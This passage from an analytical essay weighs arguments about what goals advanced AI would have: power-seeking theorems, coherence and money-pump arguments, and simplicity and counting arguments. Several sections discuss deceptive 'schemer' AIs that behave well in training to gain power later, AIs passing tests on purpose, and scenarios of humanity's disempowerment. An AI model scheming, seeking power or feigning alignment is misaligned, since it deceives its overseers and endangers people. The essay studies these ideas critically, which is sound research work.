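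Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A preference for having more choices can even work against survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice if she survives. Other things being equal, she will probably play, because playing opens up more possible plans. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

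These results depend on how freely Sia's desires can vary. Gallow lets her care about anything, including how she spends her time, so a Sia who loves calculating pi might hate stopping to gather resources. A maximiser that counts only the final number of digits would not mind the interruption. Extra matter and energy would clearly help that agent, or anyone who wants a large quantity of some physical thing, but not someone who wants a pint of milk as soon as possible. The strength of the bias therefore depends on which goals AI systems have, and Gallow concludes that this needs empirical study.

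### When options can be ranked by power

Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is bound to be useful, just as free birthday candles are. The philosopher Christian Tarsney responds in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) with definitions that do not mention the agent's own ends. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

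His simplest case is an option that offers everything another does, plus something more. If option B also included the world of music, no agent would lose by choosing it. Survival comes close to this, assuming a living agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead. So does free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Tarsney also considers power that makes an agent better able to bring about whichever outcome it chooses. Suppose an agent can give any one of the four worlds a 50 per cent chance, with the rest split evenly among the others, and that extra money or computing power would raise this to 60 per cent. Every agent with any preference among the worlds would want the increase. An agent that valued music at 1 and everything else at 0 would accept up to a one-in-six risk of getting nothing in exchange for it. Tarsney makes this point about risk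 in general terms, and it is a good reply to the charge of triviality because it concerns what agents would give up for power.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses an example with the four worlds. Option V lets the agent veto one world, and a lottery then picks evenly among the other three. Option W lets it give one world a 1/2 chance, leaving the others 1/6 each. An agent that finds three of the worlds perfect and one worthless prefers V, which guarantees a perfect world, whereas W gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that finds one world perfect and three worthless prefers W, which gives it a 1/2 chance of the perfect world instead of 1/3. Someone who knows only that the agent has some goal cannot say which option it is more likely to take.

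The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose the music lover can gamble on reaching a position that gives it a 99 per cent chance of getting the world it wants. If its present chance is 5 per cent, it would accept a risk of up to about 95 per cent of getting nothing, but if its present chance is 95 per cent, it would accept a risk of only about 4 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more informative about a superintelligence with a good chance of taking over than about AIs in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out pleasures such as a quiet private life.

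### Useful things that agents leave alone

Thorstad disputes the step from the first part of Bostrom's thesis to the second. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve a goal. Agents usually have several goals, and a means to one may interfere with another. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

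A prediction of catastrophe also requires that agents pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Plenty of people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone seeks control of the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

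Having several goals protects people only if one of the goals concerns them. A robot that cared only about chess, draughts and stamp collecting would have no objection to robbing a bank. Even a goal that concerns people must be strong enough to outweigh a large reward for acting against it. Thorstad allows for this. He says that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The danger, in his view, comes from AIs that care far too little about human disempowerment or have some other goal large enough to outweigh it.

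He doubts that training will produce errors of that size. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys and found that it collected keys for their own sake, but he thinks a system trained on almost all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make such a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This answer shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent would act, because Bostrom expects an AI with an alien goal to cooperate for as long as cooperation serves that goal.

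Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad, considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He argues that if people know nothing about an AI's goals, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so the two possibilities should roughly cancel out. He adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be alarming enough.

Thorstad replies that an AI's goals are not picked at random. He values, for example, helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers on paper does not show that he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of crimes would increase the number of swaps that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. The same may be true of an AI that learns its values in reasonably well-chosen surroundings.

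The two philosophers disagree less than this exchange suggests. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he is unsure whether aligning them will be hard. The theorems describe what is typical of agents whose goals are completely unknown. Applying them to the AIs that people build requires evidence that developers know almost as little about their AIs' goals after training.

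### Same supplies, different destinations

Resources are useful for almost any goal because they do not commit their owner to one. Two expeditions may buy the same rope, sledges and tinned food, then set out for opposite poles. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could use spare matter to create further lives and civilisations, real or simulated. A future full of simulated civilisations and a future full of paperclips might both begin with the same probes and power stations.

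Bostrom also limits what the thesis can predict. A superintelligence would pursue the shared means to serve its own final goals, but it might do so in ways nobody else would think of. So even the period of gathering resources could look different from one AI to another.

The thesis bears more directly on what an AI would destroy than on what it would build. If an AI had no use for forests, languages or people and placed no value on them, it would have a reason to clear them away whether it wanted paperclips or symphonies. Clearing them away would remove much of the variety that exists now, whatever the AI built later. But this reason is not decisive, because, as Gallow observes of Sia, his hypothetical AI, humans may help her with some of her desires while threatening others, and a future without them might leave her with fewer choices to make.

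One agent's power need not limit another's, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. They all have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one agent's power does limit another's, and the outcome affects how varied the future is. If four AIs with different favourites each kept a quarter of the available matter, the future could contain music, gardens, bridges and paperclips, but it might contain only one of these if a single AI took everything.

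The winner would still need a reason to fill that future with a single thing. Needing resources is not such a reason unless the winner values growth for its own sake.

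## Must a capable agent have one consistent objective?

According to the coherence argument, an agent with competing wants would often waste its own resources, so perhaps rationality would require any sufficiently capable AI to replace those wants with one consistent objective. Coherence here means having preferences consistent enough for one utility function to describe them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) before attacking it. Its first premise is that an agent that does not act like a maximiser of expected utility (the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) will sometimes pick a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another it could have picked. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not make such mistakes, and its conclusion is that such AI will act like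 a maximiser of expected utility.

### Three swaps and a loss

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and ten coins. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one coin, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and a coin, and finally A for B and a coin. The agent accepts both times. It now has A again, but only seven coins.

Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

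Ordinary motives can produce such a loop. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher title when it means giving up only $500 in salary, but prefers the higher salary when the difference is $1,000. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can keep moving the academic through the three posts indefinitely, collecting the fee each time.

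An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape the simple version. It stops at C because it knows that if it accepts B, it will go on to pay for A. Gustafsson answers with a different sequence, in which the agent starts with A and may accept only one of three offers. It can first pay a coin to keep A and end the dealing. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. It would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus a coin. If its preference for A over B is worth more than a coin, it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

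### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about expected utility. Its four conditions apply to preferences between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

| Condition | What it requires | How an agent might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | It cannot compare a career in law with one in music |
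| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some third thing does not change which one the agent prefers | It changes its mind when a coin toss may cancel the whole choice |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse | It refuses any risk of death, however tiny, for any gain |

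An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if someone could give each outcome a number, u, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every number or adding a million to each doesn't change which lottery has the higher average.

Many people's choices violate independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky's main defence of coherence, adapts an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). The second means that 0.45 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides makes 0.9 ×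 u($5 million) greater than u($1 million), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that cancels everything half the time. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If play continues after the toss, the person pays another penny to switch back.

The theorem establishes what follows if an agent meets the four conditions. Money pumps are not part of it, and anyone who expects future AI to meet the conditions needs a further argument.

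### One utility function, a hundred values

Even if every advanced AI met all four conditions, its objective need not be simple. In Yudkowsky's own illustration, Alice wants both apples and oranges. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. This leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. She could have avoided the loss and still wanted both fruits by trading at consistent rates, for example by treating an orange as worth two apples.

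The same holds for strawberries, plums and any number of other goods. An agent that trades off a hundred values at consistent rates has one utility function and still holds all hundred values. Yudkowsky stresses that he has not proved that there is some separate thing called utility which people should pursue instead of what they wanted before. One could just as well measure everything against the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds.

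The theorem does not favour linear goals either. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, but utility can rise with the amount of a good along any curve. Suppose an agent gives 1 unit of music a utility of 0, 10 units a utility of 1 and 100 units a utility of 2. It is then indifferent between 10 units for certain and an even chance of 1 or 100. This agent is coherent, though its returns from music diminish steeply. The earlier AI that divided its matter almost equally between music, gardens, bridges and paperclips and the one that made only music were also coherent, so coherence gives neither a reason to become more like the other.

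So the coherence argument cannot show that single-objective futures are typical, even if every step is sound. Whether the steps are sound still matters, because many predictions about advanced AI, including the theorems about power, assume that the AI is a maximiser.

### The twitching robot

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot only twitches, and a utility function gives it one point whenever it does what it would have done anyway, and zero otherwise. The robot maximises that function perfectly, though it has no goal in any ordinary sense. An agent caught in a money pump also counts as a maximiser if its utility function gives it a point for each cycle of trades.

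The trick works because this utility function ranks whole histories of the world, including the robot's own actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, paying to return to the same state would be a loss. But no theorem implies that an AI must care only about such states, and Shah notes that they leave out some of what people care about. For example, the world may look much the same whether someone keeps a promise or breaks it.

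Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he argues that this is a fact about the people who build AI and that mathematics alone cannot establish it. That fact may well be enough, because developers who reward an AI for finishing tasks will penalise it for going round in circles, even if some utility function would make that behaviour optimal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals.

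Yudkowsky starts from an agent that already wants things and does not waste them. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But if a machine is much more capable than people, they may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, so it would look coherent to them. This is a sensible reason to use expected utility as a rough model of a very capable AI, but it doesn't help predict what the AI would want.

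### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own objection concerns completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves remarked, in a passage the economists Karni and Vierø quote, that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither choose between two things nor call them equally desirable.

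Someone could try to take money from a person with a gap in their preferences by offering a series of swaps. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. The person has lost the dollar, though neither swap went against a preference. But they don't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a rule that people never choose something they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the person would then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone.

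Thornley shows that this rule protects an agent against every money pump aimed at gaps. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

Gustafsson agrees that this kind of pump does not force anyone to lose money, but he still defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. He assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, whereas Thornley's rule takes past refusals into account. He also requires rational preferences to be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely. These may be good standards for judging a person, but they are less useful for forecasting, since engineers could build a machine that remembers what it has turned down, and a machine may never meet the traders in the examples.

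Yudkowsky believes the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem, a result by the statistician Abraham Wald. Thornley replies that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent needs them. He seems right, which leaves the coherence argument without a proof of its first step.

Gaps in an AI's preferences could affect how much of the present world survives. An AI with such a gap between a forest and a concert hall would have no reason to replace one with the other, even if it could make the hall slightly better, but it would have no reason to protect the forest either.

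### Useful machines that maximise nothing

Grace defends a weaker conclusion than that of the original argument. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she replies to Shah that the arguments do imply a pressure towards having goals, because an agent that wants things and notices that it is wasting them has some reason to change.

In her later list of counterarguments, Grace asks how strong this pressure is. She imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep a house tidy. Nothing leads the robot to look for new ways to tidy or to examine its own consistency, so it would have no tendency to become a maximiser, however long it worked.

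Buyers might want AIs that stop short of maximising an objective. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI could forecast and plan like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without taking every step that would raise profits. If maximisers do great damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, milder versions of the same fault would annoy customers long before any catastrophe. But buyers also have a reason to want more goal-directed machines, which save them the trouble of working out how to reach an objective. Grace expects the market to settle short of full maximisation, but closer to it than would be best for society, because people other than the buyers bear some of the harm.

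Even an agent that tries to become coherent may fail. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and lowers their value to match that of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges and is indifferent between oranges and pears, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than successful repairs, but does not know.

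### Evolution's many values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes further and argues that an intelligent agent could not work with a single objective. Natural selection has given animals many internal tests that stand in for selection itself, which he calls vicarious selectors, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. Pain, fear, curiosity and attachment work in similar ways, and in humans so do beliefs and social norms. These tests often conflict, and Heylighen holds that nothing in the body combines their results into one score.

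He thinks the conflict is useful. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. An animal approaching something can turn and flee when it hears a twig crack. Because each value limits the others, none can drive the animal to an extreme.

These examples show many values at work, but not incoherence. A utility function can give food more value when a person is hungry, and a sensible maximiser would also run when it heard a twig crack. To be incoherent, the dieter would have to do something like pay for a cake, pay someone to take it away, and then buy it back, though nothing had changed in the meantime. People sometimes behave like this, but it is hard to see how it helps them adapt.

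Heylighen also says that all these tests evolved because they served fitness. Selection by a single measure thus produced creatures that want food, company and music, and few of them want fitness as such. This is a good precedent for an AI trained on a single score not necessarily wanting only that score. But it is only one precedent, and AI training differs from evolution in many ways. Heylighen insists that language models have no drive to survive and take their values from human text.

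### Too many possibilities to compute

Heylighen's second argument is about computation. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰ ways, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. The physical world allows even more possibilities. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider an endless list that includes hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and sunspots. Its solutions would also interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but creates a risk of rust.

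Heylighen concludes that no agent could compute a complete utility function in an open world, because it cannot examine everything that might be relevant. Researchers call this the frame problem. Something has to direct the agent's attention before it starts to calculate. Heylighen thinks values do this, and that an agent without a rich set of them would not know what to attend to.

Heylighen's argument conflates scoring an outcome with finding the best way to reach it, which can be far harder. In chess, scoring is easy because anyone who knows the rules can see who has won. Finding the best move by checking every continuation is impossible, yet chess programs beat every human player without attempting it. They search a small part of the possibilities and use rough guides, such as the value of the pieces left on the board. Heylighen accepts that rough guides overcome the problem of having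 too many possibilities to check, so a paperclip maximiser could use them too. It would deal with the obstacles that most reduced paperclip production and ignore lesser ones such as sunspots.

The argument does rule out a perfect maximiser, as Grace and Yudkowsky would agree. It is also another reason to expect any proxy for human values to leave something out. That is a problem for people who want to give an AI human values, but not for a paperclip maximiser, because a count of paperclips captures its whole goal even though it leaves out nearly everything that matters to people.

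### A single goal and a narrow niche

Finally, Heylighen argues that an AI obsessed with one goal would have a very narrow range of uses. He thinks language models succeed because they adapt to each request and draw on the many values in their training texts. If developers forced a model to judge every thought by how much it contributed to making paperclips, he argues, the model would become less creative and less intelligent, even at making paperclips.

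This would be true of an AI that refused to think about anything except paperclips. But a single final goal can require many instrumental ones, as with the paperclip maximiser's mines and research institutes. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, expects a superintelligence to reflect constantly on its instrumental goals, because the best ones depend on its circumstances. A paperclip maximiser could take up metallurgy, then diplomacy, and drop each when it stopped being useful. It could even encourage idle curiosity in part of itself, if that tended to lead to more paperclips.

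Heylighen's argument is stronger as an account of how a flexible mind develops. If an AI can only become widely capable by learning from a wide range of human activity, it may pick up many values, and a single-minded superintelligence might be possible but hard to produce by accident. This is a claim about which goals are typical of trained systems, so the best evidence would come from studying those systems, including measuring how consistent their preferences are.

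### Keep, merge or drop

A mind that began with many values might not keep them all once it started to examine them.

Bostrom and Omohundro argue that an agent has reason to keep any final goal because it judges a change by the goals it has now, and Häggström accepts this. The argument applies to a hundred goals as well as to one, since the agent would see dropping any of them as a loss.

Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip within reach if it refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximiser works out that obeying will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

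An agent whose values conflict may have a reason to merge them. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) considers agents that behave like a group of members with different goals, and reports an argument by Nate Soares that the members would make contracts that fill the gaps in the group's preferences. Suppose that one part of an agent cares only about music and another only about gardens, and each can veto any change. Tomorrow the agent will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would add 10 units of music and remove 1 unit of garden, and the other would add 10 units of garden and remove 1 unit of music. One part would veto either offer, so the agent would refuse whichever came. If the two parts agree today to accept either offer, each gains an average of 4.5 units of what it cares about.

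After the agreement, the agent trades music against gardens at a definite rate, so a single utility function that includes both values may now describe it. Whether the agent would keep making both at a large scale depends on the shape of that function, as it did with the four goods. The argument also requires that the parts can foresee such offers and bind themselves in advance. A real mind may not divide into parts that bargain.

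The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give a reason why an agent might drop a goal altogether. As Häggström reports their argument, a superintelligence would by definition surpass people in every important field, including ethics, so it would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and choose a better goal.

Häggström replies that understanding a moral claim does not make an agent care about it. An AI built only to win at the board game Go could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and still go ahead. Müller and Cannon are right only if an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but does not rule it out. He also concedes that his own argument that an AI would keep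 its goals is partly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal such as making paperclips is possible.

If all three claims were true, reflection would lead every sufficiently intelligent agent to the same morality, whatever its starting point, but the future might still be monotonous. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. An AI that followed it would have strong reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom considers a compromise in which the AI leaves people the Milky Way and converts nearly everything else.

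## Arguing from possible goals to likely ones

A mind with a pointless final goal seems possible, and neither intelligence nor consistency would necessarily rid it of that goal. To show that advanced AI would typically have such a goal, one also has to explain how AI systems get their goals. Two arguments offer an explanation without examining any particular system. The simplicity argument is that training favours goals that are easy to represent, and any goal that people would welcome is complicated. The counting argument is that far more goals are bad than good, so training will probably produce a bad one.

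### The first goal that works

Someone asked Yudkowsky whether an AI that had killed everyone would be "the boring paperclip kind", or whether it might have goals that people would find amusing or cool. He answered "Yep and nope respectively." *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, a post on LessWrong, tries to work out why he was so sure. It accepts that training is unlikely to reproduce human values exactly, but asks why training could not produce similar values that lose some of what people care about and keep the rest.

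The post takes its answer from *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. A mesa-optimiser is an agent that has its own goals and emerged from a larger selection process, as humans emerged from evolution. Neither evolution nor AI training understands what it is selecting for, so Alexander expects the first internal goal that works tolerably well to persist. Evolution gave animals hunger and lust, but it could not have given a reptile the goal of spreading its alleles (variants of its genes), because no reptile can understand what an allele is.

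Alexander imagines a robot whose trainers reward it whenever strawberries land in a metal bucket. The bucket gleams in the sunlight, so the robot learns to throw strawberries at the brightest thing nearby, which in the evening is a streetlight. A superintelligent version might turn the Earth into red objects and hurl them at the Sun.

The LessWrong post adds that training is biased towards simple models. Many simple goals would perform as well in training as a near miss would, so training would find one of them first. The post compares hoping for a near miss to hoping that a puddle on a kitchen counter will turn back into ice cubes.

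Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that a Mars rover with a small fault may well miss Mars only narrowly, because its makers aimed it there. Another replied that a deceptive AI could appear to be on course throughout training while wanting something unrelated. The first commenter compared that to a crash on the launch pad, and thought developers would probably have some technique for preventing it, or that training might shape the AI's goals before it was clever enough to deceive anyone.

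Other commenters questioned whether the result would be simple or alien. Human values may be less unusual than they look, if much of their complexity comes from curiosity and a desire for power, which other minds could share. An AI might also steer its later learning to preserve goals it formed early in training, which could leave it with several non-human values. This is a good objection, because the first goal that works depends on where the search begins and need not be the simplest one.

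### Ten bits or a thousand

The strength of the simplicity argument depends on what a network already knows when its goals form. Suppose a goal's chance of emerging from training halves with every bit (a 0 or a 1) the network needs to describe it. Suppose also that making squiggles takes 10 bits to describe and a near miss for human values takes 1,000. If both goals lead to equally good performance, the squiggle goal is 2⁹⁹⁰ (a 299-digit number) times as likely to emerge.

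Now suppose the network has already learned from people's writing what they value. Its goal can then point to where the network stores those values instead of spelling them out. A pointer of twenty bits can pick out one item from about a million, and it reduces the advantage of squiggles to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Training can close a gap of that size. For example, 20 tests could each have an even chance of eliminating a system whose goal is squiggles and no chance of eliminating the near miss.

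| Assumption | Odds before the tests, squiggles to near miss | Odds after 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| The goal must spell out human values | 2⁹⁹⁰ to 1 | 2⁹⁷⁰ to 1 |
| The goal can point to a concept the network already has | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| The goal can point to such a concept, but a system that wants squiggles passes every test on purpose | 1,024 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

Pessimists have to assume either that an AI's goals form without drawing on its concepts or that it can see through the tests. Optimists have to assume that the AI has a concept of human values before its goals form, that the tests work, and that its goals end up referring to those values rather than to something similar, such as whatever people will approve of.

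There is some support for the claim that an advanced AI would learn the concept of human values. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that systems trained mostly on human writing should occupy a small, human-like corner of the space of possible minds. Grace compares a person who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. Image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out noses. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Her comparison shows that networks can learn a complicated concept accurately. It does not show that they would want what the concept describes, since a network can also learn accurately what burglars want without sharing their goals.

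The halving rule is an assumption. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity "problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how training selects for it. One common meaning is the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. Belrose, an AI researcher, would be shocked if neural networks' bias toward simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Carlsmith judges in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that the benefits of a simpler goal are probably quite small.

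Even if each extra bit of description exactly halved a goal's chance, that would not make a dull future likely. There are 1,024 possible descriptions of 10 bits and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of 1,000 bits. Each 10-bit description is far more likely than each 1,000-bit one, but there are so many more of the longer ones that the two groups are equally likely overall. If descriptions can have any length up to 1,000 bits, and each gives a different goal, then 90 per cent of the probability goes to goals that take more than 100 bits. Almost none of these would resemble human values, though many might be intricate. If each bit divided a goal's chance by four instead of two, 99.9 per cent of the probability would go to goals of 10 bits or fewer. The argument for squiggles therefore needs a stronger bias towards simple goals than the argument against a near miss does. Yudkowsky has said that it would not shock him if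 an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones.

### Would a smarter mind simplify its goals?

An AI might also leave training with complicated goals and simplify them later. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way this could happen in *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment* (2024). He does not claim to endorse the argument, and wrote it mainly to put Yudkowsky's ideas into terms that made sense to him.

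He begins with the idea that intelligence involves compression. Someone who recognises a cat in a picture can remember the cat and forget most of the pixels. More intelligent AIs should find more patterns and so represent the world more compactly, including what they want in it.

Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are ones an agent can score by adding up many small, separate parts, without awkward boundaries. An AI whose goal is to make as many squiggles as possible in one room needs a definition of a room, which has many doubtful cases. Physics defines the whole region that the AI could ever affect much more clearly, so a goal covering that region may be simpler than a more limited one.

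Training might not prevent an AI's goal from changing. An AI that understood its situation could behave well whatever it wanted, because good behaviour would earn people's trust. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on its goal, so any pressure towards simplicity could alter the goal without anyone noticing.

Ngo sees a parallel in utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximise total welfare. Some utilitarians think welfare consists of many different goods, others reduce it to satisfied preferences, and still others to pleasure alone. A few of the last group would fill the universe with pleasure-producing matter, like the AI in Bostrom's example. Each reduction makes the theory simpler and discards more of what people ordinarily value. But many people think hard about ethics without becoming utilitarians, so even in humans, reflection does not always simplify values in this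 way.

In a follow-up, Ngo raises objections of his own. One is that highly compressed knowledge is slow to use. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution could forget many facts about the park's animals and work them out again when necessary, but remembering them is much quicker, so the theory organises the facts without replacing them. Another is that an AI might give up some intelligence to protect its present goals. Ngo thinks this objection counts mainly against squiggles and less against other misaligned goals.

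A commenter made a different objection, that a goal can get a shorter description without changing. An AI might want to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. Once it understands what an even number is, it can describe its goal as picking an even number, but it still wants what it wanted before. Ngo replied that some goals make no sense once an agent understands the world better. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth, and then learns that the Earth is round, has to want something else. The natural replacements, such as going into space or reaching the poles, are simple ideas in the new picture of the world.

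Both examples are sound, but most values seem closer to the even numbers example. People who learn that music consists of pressure waves do not usually stop wanting music or start wanting pressure waves. Ngo's argument works only if an AI values simplicity enough to give up things it cares about.

### More bad goals than good ones

The counting argument involves fewer claims about how an AI represents its goals. Carlsmith's version concerns schemers, AIs that behave well in training to gain power later. A system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will do whatever earns a high score. In this sense, more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

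Carlsmith prefers a weaker conclusion. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so people should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. He thinks much of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument.

The argument supports a wide range of outcomes better than it supports a dull one. Someone who picks a goal at random from an enormous list cannot predict it and has no particular reason to expect paperclips. Most long lists of possible goals contain far more complicated goals than simple ones.

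Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parallel one whose conclusion is false. Researchers trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each of the other problems has 19,999 conceivable answers, so the number of ways to answer them all is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times. Nearly all of these sets of answers are nonsense. If counting them were a good guide to what a network learns, this one would almost certainly have memorised its examples and failed on new problems, but such networks learn to add.

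Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained bad networks, which were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Although these networks usually lay close to good ones in the space of possible settings, ordinary training found the good ones instead.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. Like those of the theorems about power, its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If someone draws a straight line at random between two points on a circle, the probability that it is longer than one side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how they choose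 the line.

- If one picks the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

The question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. Similarly, nobody can say how likely a randomly chosen goal is to be friendly without a measure, a rule that gives each set of goals a probability. Only facts about training can justify one measure over another.

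### What the defenders would count

Some defenders reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network, because training searches through settings and many different ones produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network's settings take up 1,000 bits. A rule for addition fixes 100 of them, leaving the other 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings add correctly. A table of memorised answers fixes 600 bits, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorise. The settings that add outnumber those that memorise by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add, and the parallel argument fails.

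This reply makes the counting argument much more like the simplicity argument, because a goal with a short description leaves more settings free to vary. One response to Belrose and Pope calls the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". A critic in the same discussion asked what counting still adds once each goal has a weight. If friendly behaviour also has a short description inside a trained network, perhaps as a pointer, the same method could favour it.

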